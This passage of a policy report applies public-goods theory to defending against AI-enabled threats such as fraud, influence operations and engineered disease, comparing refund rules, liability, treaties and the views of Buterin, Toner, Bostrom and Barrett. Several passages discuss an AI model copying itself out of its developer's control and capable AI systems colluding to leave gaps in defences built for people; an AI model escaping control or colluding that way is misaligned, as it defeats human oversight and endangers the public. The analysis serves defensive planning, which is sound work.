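Safety policies mostly try to prevent accidents. Mengesha argues that developers invest too little in preparing to respond to accidents together, because the benefits would be spread across society while the costs would fall on whoever slows development or keeps emergency staff on standby. Companies also prefer to leave their plans vague, because a published rule about when to shut a system down limits what managers can do later, and a badly chosen rule may trigger false alarms or miss real harm.

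Mengesha writes that developers have clear internal triggers for tightening their safeguards, but that these deal with one type of hazard at a time and leave out problems that spread between types or are hard to classify. One example is a model that copies itself out of its developer's control but does not improve itself, so that nobody is sure how serious the situation is. In such a crisis, companies would be discussing what to do for the first time. The breach of Hugging Face happened four months after Mengesha's paper appeared, and the two companies initially dealt with it separately.

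Responding to such an escape would again involve several rules. Spotting the copies is close to best-shot, provided whoever spots them tells the others. Shutting them down is weakest-link, because if the model is running on four cloud companies' servers and only three remove it, it keeps running on the fourth.

Mengesha proposes a Scenario Response Registry, in which a public authority would keep a list of possible emergencies. Developers, cloud companies, operators of critical infrastructure and government agencies would each file a response plan for every emergency on the list, and the authority would look for gaps and conflicts between the plans. A company with good plans might get easier access to government contracts or publicly owned computers, and one that failed to act as promised could forfeit a bond.

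The registry would be useful even before everyone joined. If two of the four cloud companies have filed compatible plans, each knows what the other will do, and a regulator knows which two it still has to contact. Mengesha thinks a first version would need only a set of scenarios, some willing participants, a body to review the plans and regular exercises. The exercises matter because a company can file an impressive plan that it cannot carry out or does not intend to.

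## Which rule governs defence against AI-enabled fraud and influence operations?

Fraud and influence operations are better candidates for summation than cyberattacks or biological attacks, because both rely on many small effects. A successful scam usually harms one victim, whereas one engineered pathogen could harm the whole world. A fraud gang needs many successes to cover its costs, so every attempt that a bank, an online platform or a wary customer blocks makes fraud slightly less profitable. If they block enough attempts, some gangs give up, and even people who took no precautions face fewer scams.

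### How one bank's filter protects another bank's customers

Suppose 100 gangs target the customers of the same ten banks. Each gang can take £10,000 a year from each bank's customers, or £100,000 in total. The gangs' costs are spread evenly between zero and £100,000. If a bank installs a filter, it stops 70 per cent of attempted theft from that bank's customers.

When the first bank installs a filter, each gang's takings fall to £93,000, and the seven gangs whose costs exceed that give up. The bank's own customers now lose £279,000 a year instead of £1 million. The other nine banks have done nothing, but their customers lose a total of £630,000 less.

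| Banks with filters | Active gangs | Total losses | Saving at the next bank to install one | Saving at all ten banks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | £10.0m | £0.72m | £1.35m |
| 3 | 79 | £6.2m | £0.57m | £1.06m |
| 6 | 58 | £3.4m | £0.43m | £0.76m |

If a filter costs £800,000 a year, no bank will buy one, even if the bank refunds its customers' losses in full. But the banks as a group would gain from installing six filters, at any six banks. Each filter also makes the next one less attractive to its buyer, which is the free riding that the theory predicts under summation.

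The effect on other banks reverses if gangs can see which banks have filters and have only enough staff to make a fixed number of calls. The gangs then make all their calls to customers of the other nine banks, whose combined losses rise by the £1 million that the first bank saves. The first bank now has a reason to pay £800,000 for a filter that doesn't reduce the group's total losses. Defenders therefore spend too much in this weakest-target case.

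AI makes this kind of diversion less likely, since software can contact everyone, but it also weakens the deterrent. If AI cut every gang's costs to £20,000 or less, each gang would still take £30,000 even with filters at all ten banks, so none would give up. Each filter would then protect only the customers of the bank that paid for it.

British card fraud shows some signs that when blocking makes each attempt less rewarding, criminals compensate by attacking more people. UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) covers remote purchase fraud, in which criminals use stolen card details to buy things online, by phone or by post. Between 2016 and 2025, the average loss per case fell from £300 to £132, partly because banks began asking customers for one-time passcodes. But the number of cases more than doubled, so total losses hardly changed (£432 million in 2016 and £424 million in 2025).

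### How much fraud involves AI?

The FBI's annual internet crime report for 2025 was the first to have a separate section on AI. HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025* gives the main figures, and iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* gives those for investment scams.

| Losses in 2025 | All reported losses | Losses linked to AI |
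|---|---|---|
| US internet crime of all kinds | almost $21bn | $893m |
| US investment scams | $8.6bn | $632m |
| UK payment fraud | £1.28bn | no published figure |

Losses in complaints that referred to AI therefore make up about 4 per cent of the American total. PYMNTS's *FBI Flags $893 Million in AI-Driven Scams* reports that the FBI counted 22,364 such complaints. Many victims cannot tell whether a program wrote the messages they received, and the FBI warns that the figure may be too low. Some of the reported scams might also have succeeded without AI, so the $893 million is a poor estimate of the damage that AI caused.

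Cloned voices and faked videos don't easily explain the changes in UK fraud losses. Losses to criminals posing as a chief executive or other senior company official fell by 53 per cent in 2025, to £5.6 million, and losses to criminals posing as police or bank staff fell by 18 per cent. Losses to investment scams rose by 40 per cent, to £221.5 million. AI may well have contributed to the rise, since investment scams make up about 70 per cent of the losses that the FBI links to AI.

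### Can a few banks stop a trade?

If attempts cost attackers almost nothing, defenders can do more by blocking something that attackers still find scarce. One example is the banks that process payments for goods advertised through spam. For *Click Trajectories* (2011), Levchenko, Savage and colleagues collected three months of spam and made more than 100 purchases from the advertised sites to trace every service the sellers relied on. Three banks handled the payments for over 95 per cent of the spam-advertised medicines, replica goods and software in the study. According to the project page at ICIR, an internet research centre, one bank in Azerbaijan handled more than 60 per cent of the researchers' purchases.

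Until then, fighting spam had seemed to be a job for everyone who ran a mail server. Savage argued in Scientific American's *Secret to Stopping Spam* that closing a technical hole achieves little if it has "very little business impact on the bad guys". Spammers could easily replace a web server, but few banks would knowingly accept them as customers.

The aggregation rule at the payment stage depends on who does the blocking. If the sellers' banks have to refuse their business, the stage is weakest-link, because one willing bank is enough to keep the trade going. If the buyers' banks refuse to pay known spammers, each refusal removes some customers, and the efforts add up. Discover's *How to Stop Spammers* describes the researchers' suggestion that Visa and Mastercard could instead refuse to settle payments to spammers' accounts, so that thousands of banks would not each have to act. Card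 companies already did this for some online gambling.

The study mapped the existing trade and did not test whether sellers would find other banks if these three dropped them. Its findings also apply only partly to scams. Spammers needed a bank that would process card payments for a shop, whereas scammers can have victims transfer money to a mule account, an ordinary account that somebody opens or lends to receive stolen money. Mule accounts can be at any bank, though some payment firms have far more of them than others.

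### The UK reimbursement rule

In October 2024, the UK began requiring payment firms to refund people tricked into transferring money to a fraudster. The victim's firm and the firm that received the money each pay half, up to a total of £85,000 per claim. Phoebe Seers reports for Reuters that no other country requires refunds for this type of fraud.

Many banks were already refunding victims under a voluntary code. According to Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), which the UK's Payment Systems Regulator (PSR) commissioned, the code covered about 90 per cent of relevant transactions by 2022. But the receiving firms generally paid nothing, so they had little financial reason to look for mule accounts. Before the rule, the worst of them received 25 to 40 times as much scam money, relative to their total payments, as the best.

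The five receiving firms with the highest fraud rates then cut those rates by between 52 and 94 per cent, while none of the five with the lowest rates cut theirs by more than 23 per cent. Firms with unusually bad figures in one period often improve in the next anyway, but that alone can't easily explain a fall of more than half at all five. In interviews, firms also said that the prospect of paying refunds had led them to invest in better controls, and one described the rule as "the main driver behind the investment".

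Frontier Economics estimates that losses to scams within its definition were 21 per cent lower in the rule's first year than in 2023, a fall of £73 million a year. It could not say how much of this the rule caused, because the rule applied to every firm at once and left no comparison group.

UK Finance, which represents the banks, reports that losses to this type of fraud rose by 19 per cent in 2025. The two findings are compatible because UK Finance counts a scam when a bank closes the claim, while Frontier Economics counts it when the victim pays and includes only scams reported within six months. An investment scam can take 18 months to come to light, so many of the claims that banks closed in 2025 probably date from before the rule. This delay also makes it too early to know whether the rule has reduced investment scams, which made up 38 per cent of the losses in UK Finance's figures.

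In the refund rule's first 18 months, firms returned £316 million to victims, or 88 per cent of qualifying losses, according to the PSR (2026). Firms rejected only 3 per cent of claims for customer carelessness, and the regulator sees no sign that the promise of a refund has made people less careful.

The rule may also have diverted some fraud to transfers abroad, which it does not cover. Consumers' losses on these transfers rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025, after several stable years. If the rule caused the whole increase, this would cancel out more than half of the £73 million. Frontier Economics estimates that the rule costs firms an extra £44–56 million a year. After counting this possible diversion and an estimated £18 million of benefits from scams that victims had yet to report, it estimates a net benefit of between −£4 million and £8 million. It still thinks the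 rule was worthwhile, because scams would probably have increased without it, partly because of AI.

The consumer group Which? also points to transfers within the same bank, which the rule leaves out too. These transfers more than tripled in 2025, but losses on them reached only £9.2 million, so they explain little of the change.

Splitting the refund also has a drawback. A bank that used to refund its customers in full now pays only half, so it keeps only half of the saving from its own filter, and the rest goes to the receiving firm. In the example with ten banks, the first bank's saving would fall from £721,000 to about £360,000. The split makes sense if receiving firms were neglecting cheap ways to stop fraud, and the large improvements at the worst of them suggest that they were.

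Online platforms and phone companies pay nothing under the rule, although UK Finance's data suggest that 66 per cent of cases begin online and another 17 per cent by phone or text message. The online cases tend to be small and account for only 32 per cent of losses. A trial with one major platform supports the banks' view that platforms could do more, though banks have an interest in making other industries share the cost. The platform detected 30 per cent more fraudulent adverts when UK Finance shared intelligence with it.

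### AI persuasion and influence operations

An influence operation tries to change what people believe or do, often while hiding who is behind it. Skilled persuaders used to be scarce, but AI has largely removed that limit. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which 6,923 people held text conversations with AI systems or human persuaders.

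In the first experiment, people rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation. Elite competitive debaters, who had chosen the topics and prepared for them, moved opinions an average of 8.3 points compared with a neutral chat. AI systems moved them 4.6 points more. In another experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to charity. Professional canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence, and AI raised it by 21.3 pence.

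The advantage seems to come from the amount of information that AI can put into a conversation. When the researchers limited an AI system to messages of human length, written at human speed, it did no better than debaters they had coached. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted how persuasive it was better than the number of accurate claims did. People were also bad at spotting false claims, so a defence that relies on each person's scepticism is unlikely to achieve much.

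When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the effect of the AI conversations had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and that of human persuaders was no longer detectable. The participants had also agreed to join a paid study, where a typical conversation lasted 14 minutes, whereas a covert operation has to find people willing to talk to a stranger for that long. Hackenburg and colleagues note that exposure varies far more than persuasiveness does, so the number of people an operation reaches can matter more than how well it argues.

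Defenders' efforts to reduce an operation's reach add up. Suppose an operation holds 100,000 conversations a month, spread evenly over five platforms. If any one of them removes enough fake accounts to prevent three-quarters of its share, the total falls by 15 per cent. The operator can start again elsewhere if new accounts are easy to get, so checks on who opens an account may be the bottleneck, as banks were for the spammers.

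AI developers' own safeguards are less likely to add up in this way, because an operator can use whichever capable model refuses least. Operators may have many such models to choose from, since the systems in the experiments included ChatGPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were well behind the leading models by late 2026.

The summation rule fits influence operations less well than fraud. A government that wants to sway a foreign election doesn't need to make a profit, so blocking part of its campaign may not persuade it to stop. Content can also spread between platforms. If one site leaves up a forged video and users copy it to others, the careful sites lose part of the benefit of their work, and the defence becomes more like a weaker-link good.

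### Labels that show where media came from

Some defences achieve little until most actors join. Payment firms told Frontier Economics that shared fraud data become valuable only once participation is widespread. Provenance labels, which record where a picture, video or sound recording came from, have a similar problem.

A label on a genuine picture helps people who see that picture and check the label. Labels would help more if people could distrust any picture without one, but that works only if nearly all genuine pictures have labels. Suppose that one picture in ten is fake and that forgers cannot produce a valid label.

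| Genuine pictures with a label | Chance that an unlabelled picture is fake |
|---|---|
| 0% | 10% |
| 50% | 18% |
| 90% | 53% |
| 99% | 92% |

Labelling the first half of all genuine pictures raises the chance that an unlabelled picture is fake by only eight percentage points, while going from 50 to 90 per cent raises it by 35. Early contributions are therefore the least useful, the opposite of summation with diminishing returns. A camera maker that moves first pays for labels when viewers can infer almost nothing from a missing one.

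A label also has to survive every step between the camera and the viewer. If the camera, the editing program and the platform each have an 80 per cent chance of adding or keeping it, only 51 per cent of genuine pictures arrive with a label. Labelling is a weakest-link good along that path, because if a platform strips labels from uploads, nobody who sees the picture there benefits from the camera maker's work.

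Labels are more promising against forged evidence than against persuasive argument. If a video of the chief executive asking for a transfer has no label, an employee could take that as a warning that it is fake. But an AI system can change someone's mind with text alone, and Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive.

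## What repairs under-provision, and does the repair need a central authority?

Voluntary effort falls short for different reasons. Volunteer maintainers fall behind with repairs, DNA suppliers gain little from screening, and a bank ignores the losses that its filter would prevent at other banks. A remedy for one problem can be useless against another. For example, a grant that helps the most careful DNA supplier screen even better does nothing about the suppliers that don't screen at all.

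### Helping the weakest link

In the earlier ten-actor example, the tenth actor has little at stake and stops at 0.7 units of effort, although the optimum is 2.2 units from everyone. Moving to the optimum would leave the tenth actor worse off by 0.74 and each of the others better off by 2.4. The other nine would gain enough to make up the tenth actor's loss many times over, but the form of their help matters.

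| What the other nine do | Cost of the help | How often the defence holds |
|---|---|---|
| Give the tenth actor cash with no conditions | whatever they give | 50% |
| Pay it to make 2.2 units of effort | 0.74 | 89% |
| Add the missing 1.5 units themselves | 1.5 | 89% |
| Make all 2.2 units for it, because it has stopped trying | 2.2 | 89% |

Unconditional cash achieves nothing here because, in Varian's model, effort depends on an actor's costs and benefits, not on its wealth. It can work, however, if the weak actor wants protection but can't afford it. A conditional payment is cheapest, but somebody has to check that the tenth actor did the work. Help in kind, such as the Linux Foundation's shared repair team, needs less checking because the helpers do the work themselves, but an actor that expects help may stop making any effort itself.

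Payments can repair a weak link, but raising the money for them is itself a free-riding problem. Any one of the nine would gain 2.4 by paying 0.74, but would rather another paid. If they can't confer, there is a 27 per cent chance that nobody pays, by Diekmann's formula.

### How the world paid to eradicate smallpox

Smallpox still killed between 1.5 and 2 million people in 1967. In his chapter for the International Task Force on Global Public Goods, Barrett reports that eradication was worth at least $1 billion a year to developing countries, mostly in lives saved. It was worth $350 million a year to industrial countries, which no longer had to vaccinate anyone.

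Barrett puts the benefit-cost ratio of smallpox eradication at 459 to one, but he counts only the foreign aid, about $98 million, as a cost. He also writes that the poor countries where smallpox remained paid two-thirds of the total. The full cost was therefore closer to $300 million and the ratio about 150 to one, which is still very high.

The United States alone gained $150 million a year from smallpox eradication, more than the entire aid bill. By Barrett's test, it had reason enough to pay for everything. Yet the money was hard to raise. The World Health Assembly, the governing body of the World Health Organization (WHO), voted for compulsory charges on its members, which supplied about a third of the aid. The rest depended on donors, who gave little even when smallpox survived only in the Horn of Africa. Free riding was part of the reason, but Barrett puts more weight on governments'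 failure to understand how much they would save.

Getting every country to take part was easier than getting donors to pay, because even the last country had reason to finish once it had the means. If it had still preferred to do nothing, the situation would have been a Prisoner's Dilemma, and somebody would have had to pay or force it to act.

Luck also helped the smallpox campaign. Smallpox has no animal host, whereas an earlier attempt to eradicate yellow fever collapsed after researchers found that monkeys carried it. A break in Sudan's civil war, which the WHO had no power to bring about, may also have been essential.

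Eradicating smallpox was such a good investment because the spending could stop afterwards. That isn't true of most defences against AI-enabled threats. Software maintainers will keep finding new flaws and DNA suppliers will keep receiving orders to screen, so anybody who helps a weak link in these defences should expect to keep paying.

### Paying for a best-shot good

When no single country gains enough to pay for a best-shot good, several can share the cost. States already do this for United Nations peacekeeping, without a world government. Every member pays an assessed share. The five permanent members of the Security Council, any of which can veto an operation, pay about 22 per cent more than their share of the ordinary budget. Barrett thinks compulsory shares help partly because no country has to fear paying while others don't.

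Enforcement is weak, though. A member that falls two years behind on its payments loses its vote in the General Assembly, and 30 states had lost theirs as of May 1999. The United States negotiated a lower share by withholding payments.

Communities can also raise money without a state. Buterin (2025), in *d/acc*, describes quadratic funding, in which a shared pool tops up donations to projects and favours those with many small donors. He concedes that it tends to become a popularity contest. This makes it a poor way to find weak links, because programs that people use every day attract money while the obscure code beneath them gets none, even though that code may be an attacker's easiest way in.

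In Buterin's newer scheme, deep funding, jurors answer narrower questions, such as which of two pieces of code contributed more to a third. Anyone can submit an AI model that answers the same questions for thousands of other pairs, and the models whose answers best match the jurors' get the most weight. This should bring more money to obscure code. Somebody still has to provide the money, so deep funding is mainly a way to divide it and only partly a way to raise it.

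Before they pay, funders should settle how the provider will share the result. Suppose a defensive tool costs 50 to develop and would be worth 10 to each of ten countries. Each contributes 5, and the developer then charges each country 9 to use the tool. They will pay, because 9 is less than the tool is worth to them and they cannot recover the first 5, but each has now spent 14 on something worth 10. A contract that requires the developer to publish the tool, or fixes the price in advance, prevents this.

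Balvi, a fund associated with Buterin, takes the first approach and supports only open-source projects, according to his essay *My techno-optimism* (2023). Openness suits vaccines and air filters better than lists of unpatched software flaws, because publishing those lists would help attackers. For software flaws, the condition should be prompt disclosure to whoever can fix them, as with the findings from Project Glasswing.

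### Fines, liability and due care

Under summation, one actor can provide the right amount of protection if it has to count everybody's losses. Varian achieves this with a fine, F, that the actor pays if the defence fails. Its expected payoff is then

vP(X) − F(1 − P(X)) − cx

In the ten-actor example, a failure costs the other nine 90 in total. If an actor is fined that amount for failing, it has 100 at stake and adds effort until the chance of failure falls to the optimum of one in a hundred.

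The fine should fall on the actor that can reduce the risk most cheaply, known in law as the least-cost avoider. If the court fined an actor that pays 2 per unit of effort, that actor would spend 7.8 and cut the chance of failure to one in fifty. An actor that pays 1 per unit would spend 4.6 and cut it to one in a hundred.

Under strict liability, the actor has to pay however careful it was, and the money goes to the victims. Each of the other nine is fully compensated and ends up with 10 whether the defence holds or not, so they make no effort. Varian warns that large awards could also tempt people to become victims. Under summation, the nine's lack of effort does no harm, since the lowest-cost provider should do all the work anyway. Under weakest-link, it leads to a breach that the tenth actor can do nothing to prevent.

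Weakest-link goods therefore need a negligence rule. The court sets a standard of due care, and an actor pays for other people's losses only if it fell below that standard. In the example with one careless actor, the right standard is 2.2 units. The careless actor would rather do less, but it could then owe 90, so it complies. The defence is as good as with a conditional payment, but the careless actor bears the cost.

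A court or regulator is unlikely to find exactly the right standard. The table shows the group's total benefit minus its costs under different standards in the same example.

| Standard of care | How often the defence holds | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 39 |
| 1 unit | 63% | 48 |
| 2.2 units | 89% | 60 |
| 4 units | 98% | 50 |

Even a standard set at less than half the right level, or at nearly double it, is much better than none. Varian adds that a due-care rule works under summation too, and under any other aggregation rule, so it is the safer choice when nobody is sure which aggregation rule applies. It also gives everybody a level to aim for. In the laboratory, managers likewise set a target in their most effective messages, by asking for a specific high level of effort.

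Liability has less effect on an actor that can't pay. If the actor in the summation example could afford a fine of only 20, it would have 30 at stake and would stop when the chance of failure was one in thirty. Catastrophic attacks make this worse, because the damage could exceed what any company owns. A lawsuit also won't deter an attacker who expects to die or disappear.

Buterin wants to hold AI's users, its developers and the companies that offer it as a service liable for the harm it causes. He also suggests holding owners liable if an AI takes over their equipment, for example by hacking, on the way to a catastrophe. This would give owners of poorly protected servers a reason to secure them. Varian's analysis suggests combining owner liability with a due-care standard. Even a careful owner could have lost control of a server when attackers were exploiting the PHP flaws before any patch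 existed.

### Why treaties suit some goods better than others

According to Barrett, treaties can help with summation goods but may be the wrong tool for weakest-link goods, because these need every country and any country can refuse to join a treaty.

Suppose five of the ten actors, each with 10 at stake, sign an agreement to act as one. Under summation, they weigh their combined stake of 50 instead of 10 each, so they raise the chance that the defence holds from 90 to 98 per cent, which is most of the possible improvement. Under weakest-link, they would achieve nothing unless the other five raised their effort too.

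The summation agreement has a different problem, which is that every signatory would gain by leaving. Each signatory expects a payoff of 9.0, while outsiders get 9.8 without contributing. If one signatory leaves, the remaining four still bring the defence to 97.5 per cent, and the one that left gets 9.75. The agreement therefore needs some way to punish signatories that leave.

With a weakest-link good, an actor gains nothing by leaving the agreement to free ride, so the agreement mainly has to assure members that the others will contribute. It also needs a payment or penalty for any actor with too little at stake to contribute otherwise.

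The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer, shows how a treaty can sustain contributions to a summation good. It banned trade in certain chemicals, and in products containing them, between members and outsiders. It took effect only once at least 11 countries, accounting for two-thirds of world consumption, had joined. Suppose staying out saves a country 5 but costs it 0.1 in lost trade for each member. The country stays out when there are 20 members, because it loses only 2, but joins when there are 80, because it would lose 8. From 1990, industrial countries also covered the extra costs of poorer members.

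Barrett reports that by 2006, members of the Montreal Protocol were eliminating almost 100 harmful chemicals, and its fund for poorer countries had raised $1.6 billion. But the protocol had an unusually easy task. An official analysis estimated that the United States would gain 65 times what it spent even if it made the cuts alone.

The threatened trade restrictions also have to be harmful enough to change a country's behaviour. The international body that manages Atlantic tuna has restricted trade with countries that ignore its quotas, but it had only about 35 members, so a country that overfished could sell its catch to non-members.

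Oil tankers may be Barrett's most useful example for software. From the 1920s, governments tried to limit how much oil ships could release into the sea, but nobody could enforce the limits. In the 1970s they began regulating equipment instead of behaviour, requiring separate tanks for oil and ballast water. An inspector can see whether a ship has these tanks, and a port can turn away a ship that doesn't. As more ports did so, owners had more reason to comply, until nearly all the world's tankers met the standard.

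### The EU's Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act uses market access in much the same way. It covers most hardware and software sold in the EU. Manufacturers must not sell products with known exploitable flaws, and they must repair flaws for a support period, usually at least five years. The law as adopted in 2024 set September 2026 as the date when manufacturers must start reporting flaws that attackers are exploiting, and December 2027 as the date when most other requirements take effect.

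The law is close to a due-care standard for manufacturers, but unlike Varian's, it caps the penalty regardless of how much damage a flaw does. The maximum fine for the most serious breaches is €15 million or 2.5 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €1 billion thus risks a fine of up to €25 million, even if an attack through its product costs other people €500 million. However, regulators can act before anything has gone wrong, whereas a negligence claim usually has to wait until someone has been harmed.

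The law mostly binds software makers, but the weakest-link stage is often installation. The law does not punish a hospital that takes 87 days to install a patch, though a separate EU directive, NIS2, sets security duties for many hospitals and other essential services.

The law sensibly exempts volunteers who develop open-source software non-commercially, because a fine would only encourage them to give up. Instead, manufacturers must check the open-source code they use and share any repairs they make to it with its maintainers. This turns a private fix into a best-shot good, but somebody on the project still has to review it, so the queue for review may remain.

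### Changing the rule

People can often change the aggregation rule, because it depends on how they have organised the defence. Automatic updates, for example, let the software's provider install a patch on every machine. This replaces millions of decisions with one, so the group no longer depends on the owner who is slowest to patch. The Cyber Resilience Act requires automatic updates by default where appropriate.

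A single provider's mistake can harm all of its users. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. An attacker who took control of the update system could do the same on purpose.

Providers can reduce this risk by sending an update to a few machines first. A faulty update sent to a million machines at once crashes all of them, but one sent to 1 per cent of them a day early crashes only 10,000. On the figures used earlier, a day's delay adds a 0.5 per cent chance of a successful attack, compared with 19 per cent for an owner who takes 43 days.

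Other changes instead make actors less dependent on one another. A company that stops its servers from trusting each other moves from a weakest-link problem towards a weakest-target one, because a breach of one server no longer spreads to the rest. The company can do this without cooperation from outsiders.

A government can also change who bears the loss and leave the methods to the defenders, as the UK did with its reimbursement rule.

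### Four jobs for a central authority

A central authority can raise money, set standards, compel defenders to meet them and restrict access to AI. Someone can favour public money for vaccines without favouring controls on who may run an AI model, but people arguing about centralisation often fail to distinguish between these functions.

Four writers approach the problem differently. Buterin defends d/acc, his term for decentralised and democratic, differential defensive acceleration. The policy researcher Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, argues for adapting to dangerous AI capabilities instead of trying to contain them indefinitely. Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) considers technologies so destructive that only much stronger policing and global governance could contain them. Barrett asks what states can achieve while each remains free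 to refuse to cooperate.

| | Buterin | Toner | Bostrom | Barrett |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Funding | Decentralised schemes | Large programmes of preparation | Pay for monitoring | Assessed shares and aid to poorer states |
| Standards | Wary of detailed rules | Some, such as DNA screening | Global limits on dangerous activity | Technical standards that spread through trade |
| Compelling defenders | Liability | Mostly support and incentives | Every state must police its territory | Trade penalties between states |
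| Restricting AI | Emergency pause only | Short delays | Permanent, if the technology is dangerous enough | Not discussed |

### Buterin's defensive acceleration

Buterin wants people to speed up technologies that favour defence and do not require trust in a central power. His model is Switzerland, where mountains helped a decentralised democracy survive by making invasion difficult. He worries that central authorities are often the source of danger. His example is Covid, which he thinks may have come from research that several governments funded, and which the WHO was slow to recognise as airborne.

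In the same essay he imagines a pandemic in 2042, when buildings already have good air filters and pocket devices detect the virus. About 60 per cent of people wear masks when the device warns them and stay at home when they test positive, which is enough to make the outbreak shrink. This is a summation defence with a threshold, like the filters in the earlier example, so it can succeed without everyone following the advice.

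Many of his other proposals make actors less dependent on one another. For example, a browser that isolates each website from the rest of the computer protects its user even if other people are careless. So d/acc can be a plan to build Brooks's inland dikes everywhere, and doesn't have to assume that every stage is already summation or best-shot.

In *My response to AI 2027*, Buterin (2025) answers a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others in which superhuman AI arrives by 2027 and brings either utopia or annihilation by 2030. Buterin argues that an AI could not count on success with engineered diseases, hacking or persuasion, because defenders would have better technology too. One reply is that AI would build those defences, and the most capable systems could leave gaps in them if they worked together against people. The argument therefore depends on having several independent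 AI systems, or ways for people to check a defence without trusting whoever built it.

The critics he found most persuasive said that filters, secure software and open vaccines could take decades, while powerful AI might take only a few years. He accepts that this could justify more than liability. In that case, he proposes cutting the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for one or two years. Industrial AI chips would stop working unless three international bodies all signed a permit each week, and each permit would have to cover all the chips.

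This too would change the aggregation rule. Under the unilateralist's curse, restraint fails if one developer goes ahead, but with the chips one cautious body could stop everybody, so restraint would become best-shot. This would also raise the risk of stopping safe work. If each body had an independent 16 per cent chance of wrongly refusing, as in the earlier example, at least one would refuse 40 per cent of the time.

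Buterin also has evidence against his own preference for decentralised decisions. He once let participants in a quadratic funding round pay to take money away from projects they thought harmful, and many of them hated it. *My techno-optimism* concludes that decentralised groups find it very hard to deal with harmful behaviour, and that even democratic organisations often leave this to a central board. His mechanisms look better suited to paying for vaccines than to stopping somebody from releasing a pathogen.

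### Toner's adaptation buffers

Toner's argument starts from two trends. The best AI model of the day costs more to train each year, but the cost of matching any given level of performance falls quickly. She writes that something that needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a powerful gaming laptop only a couple of years later.

Controls can therefore track the few companies at the frontier, but they can't stop a fixed capability from spreading, such as the ability to help a novice make a pathogen. Toner compares this to a world where a nuclear weapon needed less uranium every year. Inspectors would start with enrichment plants and end up watching anybody with a large plot of land, because soil contains traces of uranium. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* notes that real nuclear controls took decades of diplomacy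 and even military confrontation, although enriched uranium is a physical bottleneck.

Toner assumes that restriction is what this report calls a weakest-link good. It protects only until one capable model escapes control, and more people can build such a model every year. She opposes the strategy of Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who would track advanced chips, guard the parameters of dangerous models and strengthen developers' safeguards to keep terrorists from ever gaining access.

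She proposes instead that defenders prepare during an "adaptation buffer", the time between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability. They could train power grid operators, stockpile masks and expand DNA screening. She supports short delays in releasing models because they lengthen the buffer. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) likewise treats adaptation as a complement to restricting what AI systems can do.

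But adaptation has its own weakest-link stages, and these take the longest. In the earlier example of ten systems that trust one another, open-weight models may catch up before a patch reaches the last machine.

Toner concedes that the buffer may be too short if AI advances very quickly. She still prefers adaptation because an attempt at permanent restriction would probably fail and could leave defenders unprepared. She also limits her argument to misuse by people. She is much less confident that society can adapt to the risk of an AI system escaping control, and for that risk she finds controls on the largest computing clusters more promising.

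### Bostrom's vulnerable world

Bostrom asks what would happen if a discovery let almost anybody destroy a city, as they could if nuclear weapons were easy to build at home. Most people would never do it, but a few might, despite any deterrent. He argues that a civilisation in this position would probably be devastated unless it developed much stronger preventive policing and global governance. He offers this as a hypothesis and doesn't claim that such a discovery is certain.

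His argument assumes that restraint is a weakest-link good across the whole population. Suppose one person in a million would attempt an attack, which is 8,000 people worldwide, and each has a 0.1 per cent chance of success. At least one attack would then almost certainly succeed. If the police stopped 99 per cent of these people beforehand, 80 would remain, and the chance that at least one succeeded would still be about 8 per cent. Ordinary policing would stop far fewer than 99 per cent, because most of the criminals it catches have already committed the crime.

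Bostrom imagines an extreme solution in which everybody wears a "freedom tag" that uploads video and sound for computers to analyse. The system would have to be worldwide, because an attacker could move to a country that didn't take part. It would also make many mistakes. If it wrongly flagged one person in 10,000 each day, that would be 800,000 people.

Buterin quotes the freedom tag as an example of what he wants to avoid. Whoever controlled such a system could abuse it, and its victims would have nowhere to hide or organise. The tag would replace the risk that one of 8,000 attackers succeeds with the risk that one government becomes permanently tyrannical. Which risk is worse depends on how destructive the technology is and how likely the government is to abuse its power, and nobody has good estimates of either.

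Bostrom's conclusion also depends on how well society can defend itself after an attack. It is strongest if a single successful attack destroys everything at once. An engineered disease takes time to spread, so masks, filters and a vaccine could still save most people, and society might then tolerate the police preventing a smaller share of attacks. His conclusion is weaker for cyberattacks and weaker still for fraud, where society already survives thousands of successful attacks.

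Bostrom and Toner agree that permanent restriction would require invasive controls. Toner takes this as a reason to look for alternatives, but Bostrom would reply that for some technologies there may be none. They therefore disagree partly about whether an adequate defence exists, which has to be answered for each threat.

### Barrett's view of sovereignty

Bostrom's solution would also require states to give up much of their independence. Barrett, in his chapter for the International Task Force on Global Public Goods, doubts that a world government would be an improvement, because peoples want different things, any world government would favour some over others, and states show little interest in creating one. He would rather design institutions that make cooperation worthwhile for each state, and accept that the result will often be second best.

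His approach allows for more than one aggregation rule. A state may supply a best-shot good for its own benefit, a treaty with trade penalties can support a summation good, and aid can repair a weak link.

Persuasion takes time, and some states refuse. The WHO's constitution tries to deal with refusal by binding every member to new health regulations unless it opts out, which suits a weakest-link good. But when SARS broke out in China in 2002, the regulations required states to report only three diseases, and SARS was not one of them. China did not break them by keeping the outbreak secret. Barrett himself describes eradicating smallpox and protecting the ozone layer as relatively easy successes.

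However, national governments can provide much of the compulsion that AI safety might need, without a world government. They can already tax, set standards and prosecute, and a handful of them have authority over the companies that build the most capable models. DNA suppliers are spread more widely, but governments can use access to their markets to influence suppliers abroad, as ports did with tanker owners.
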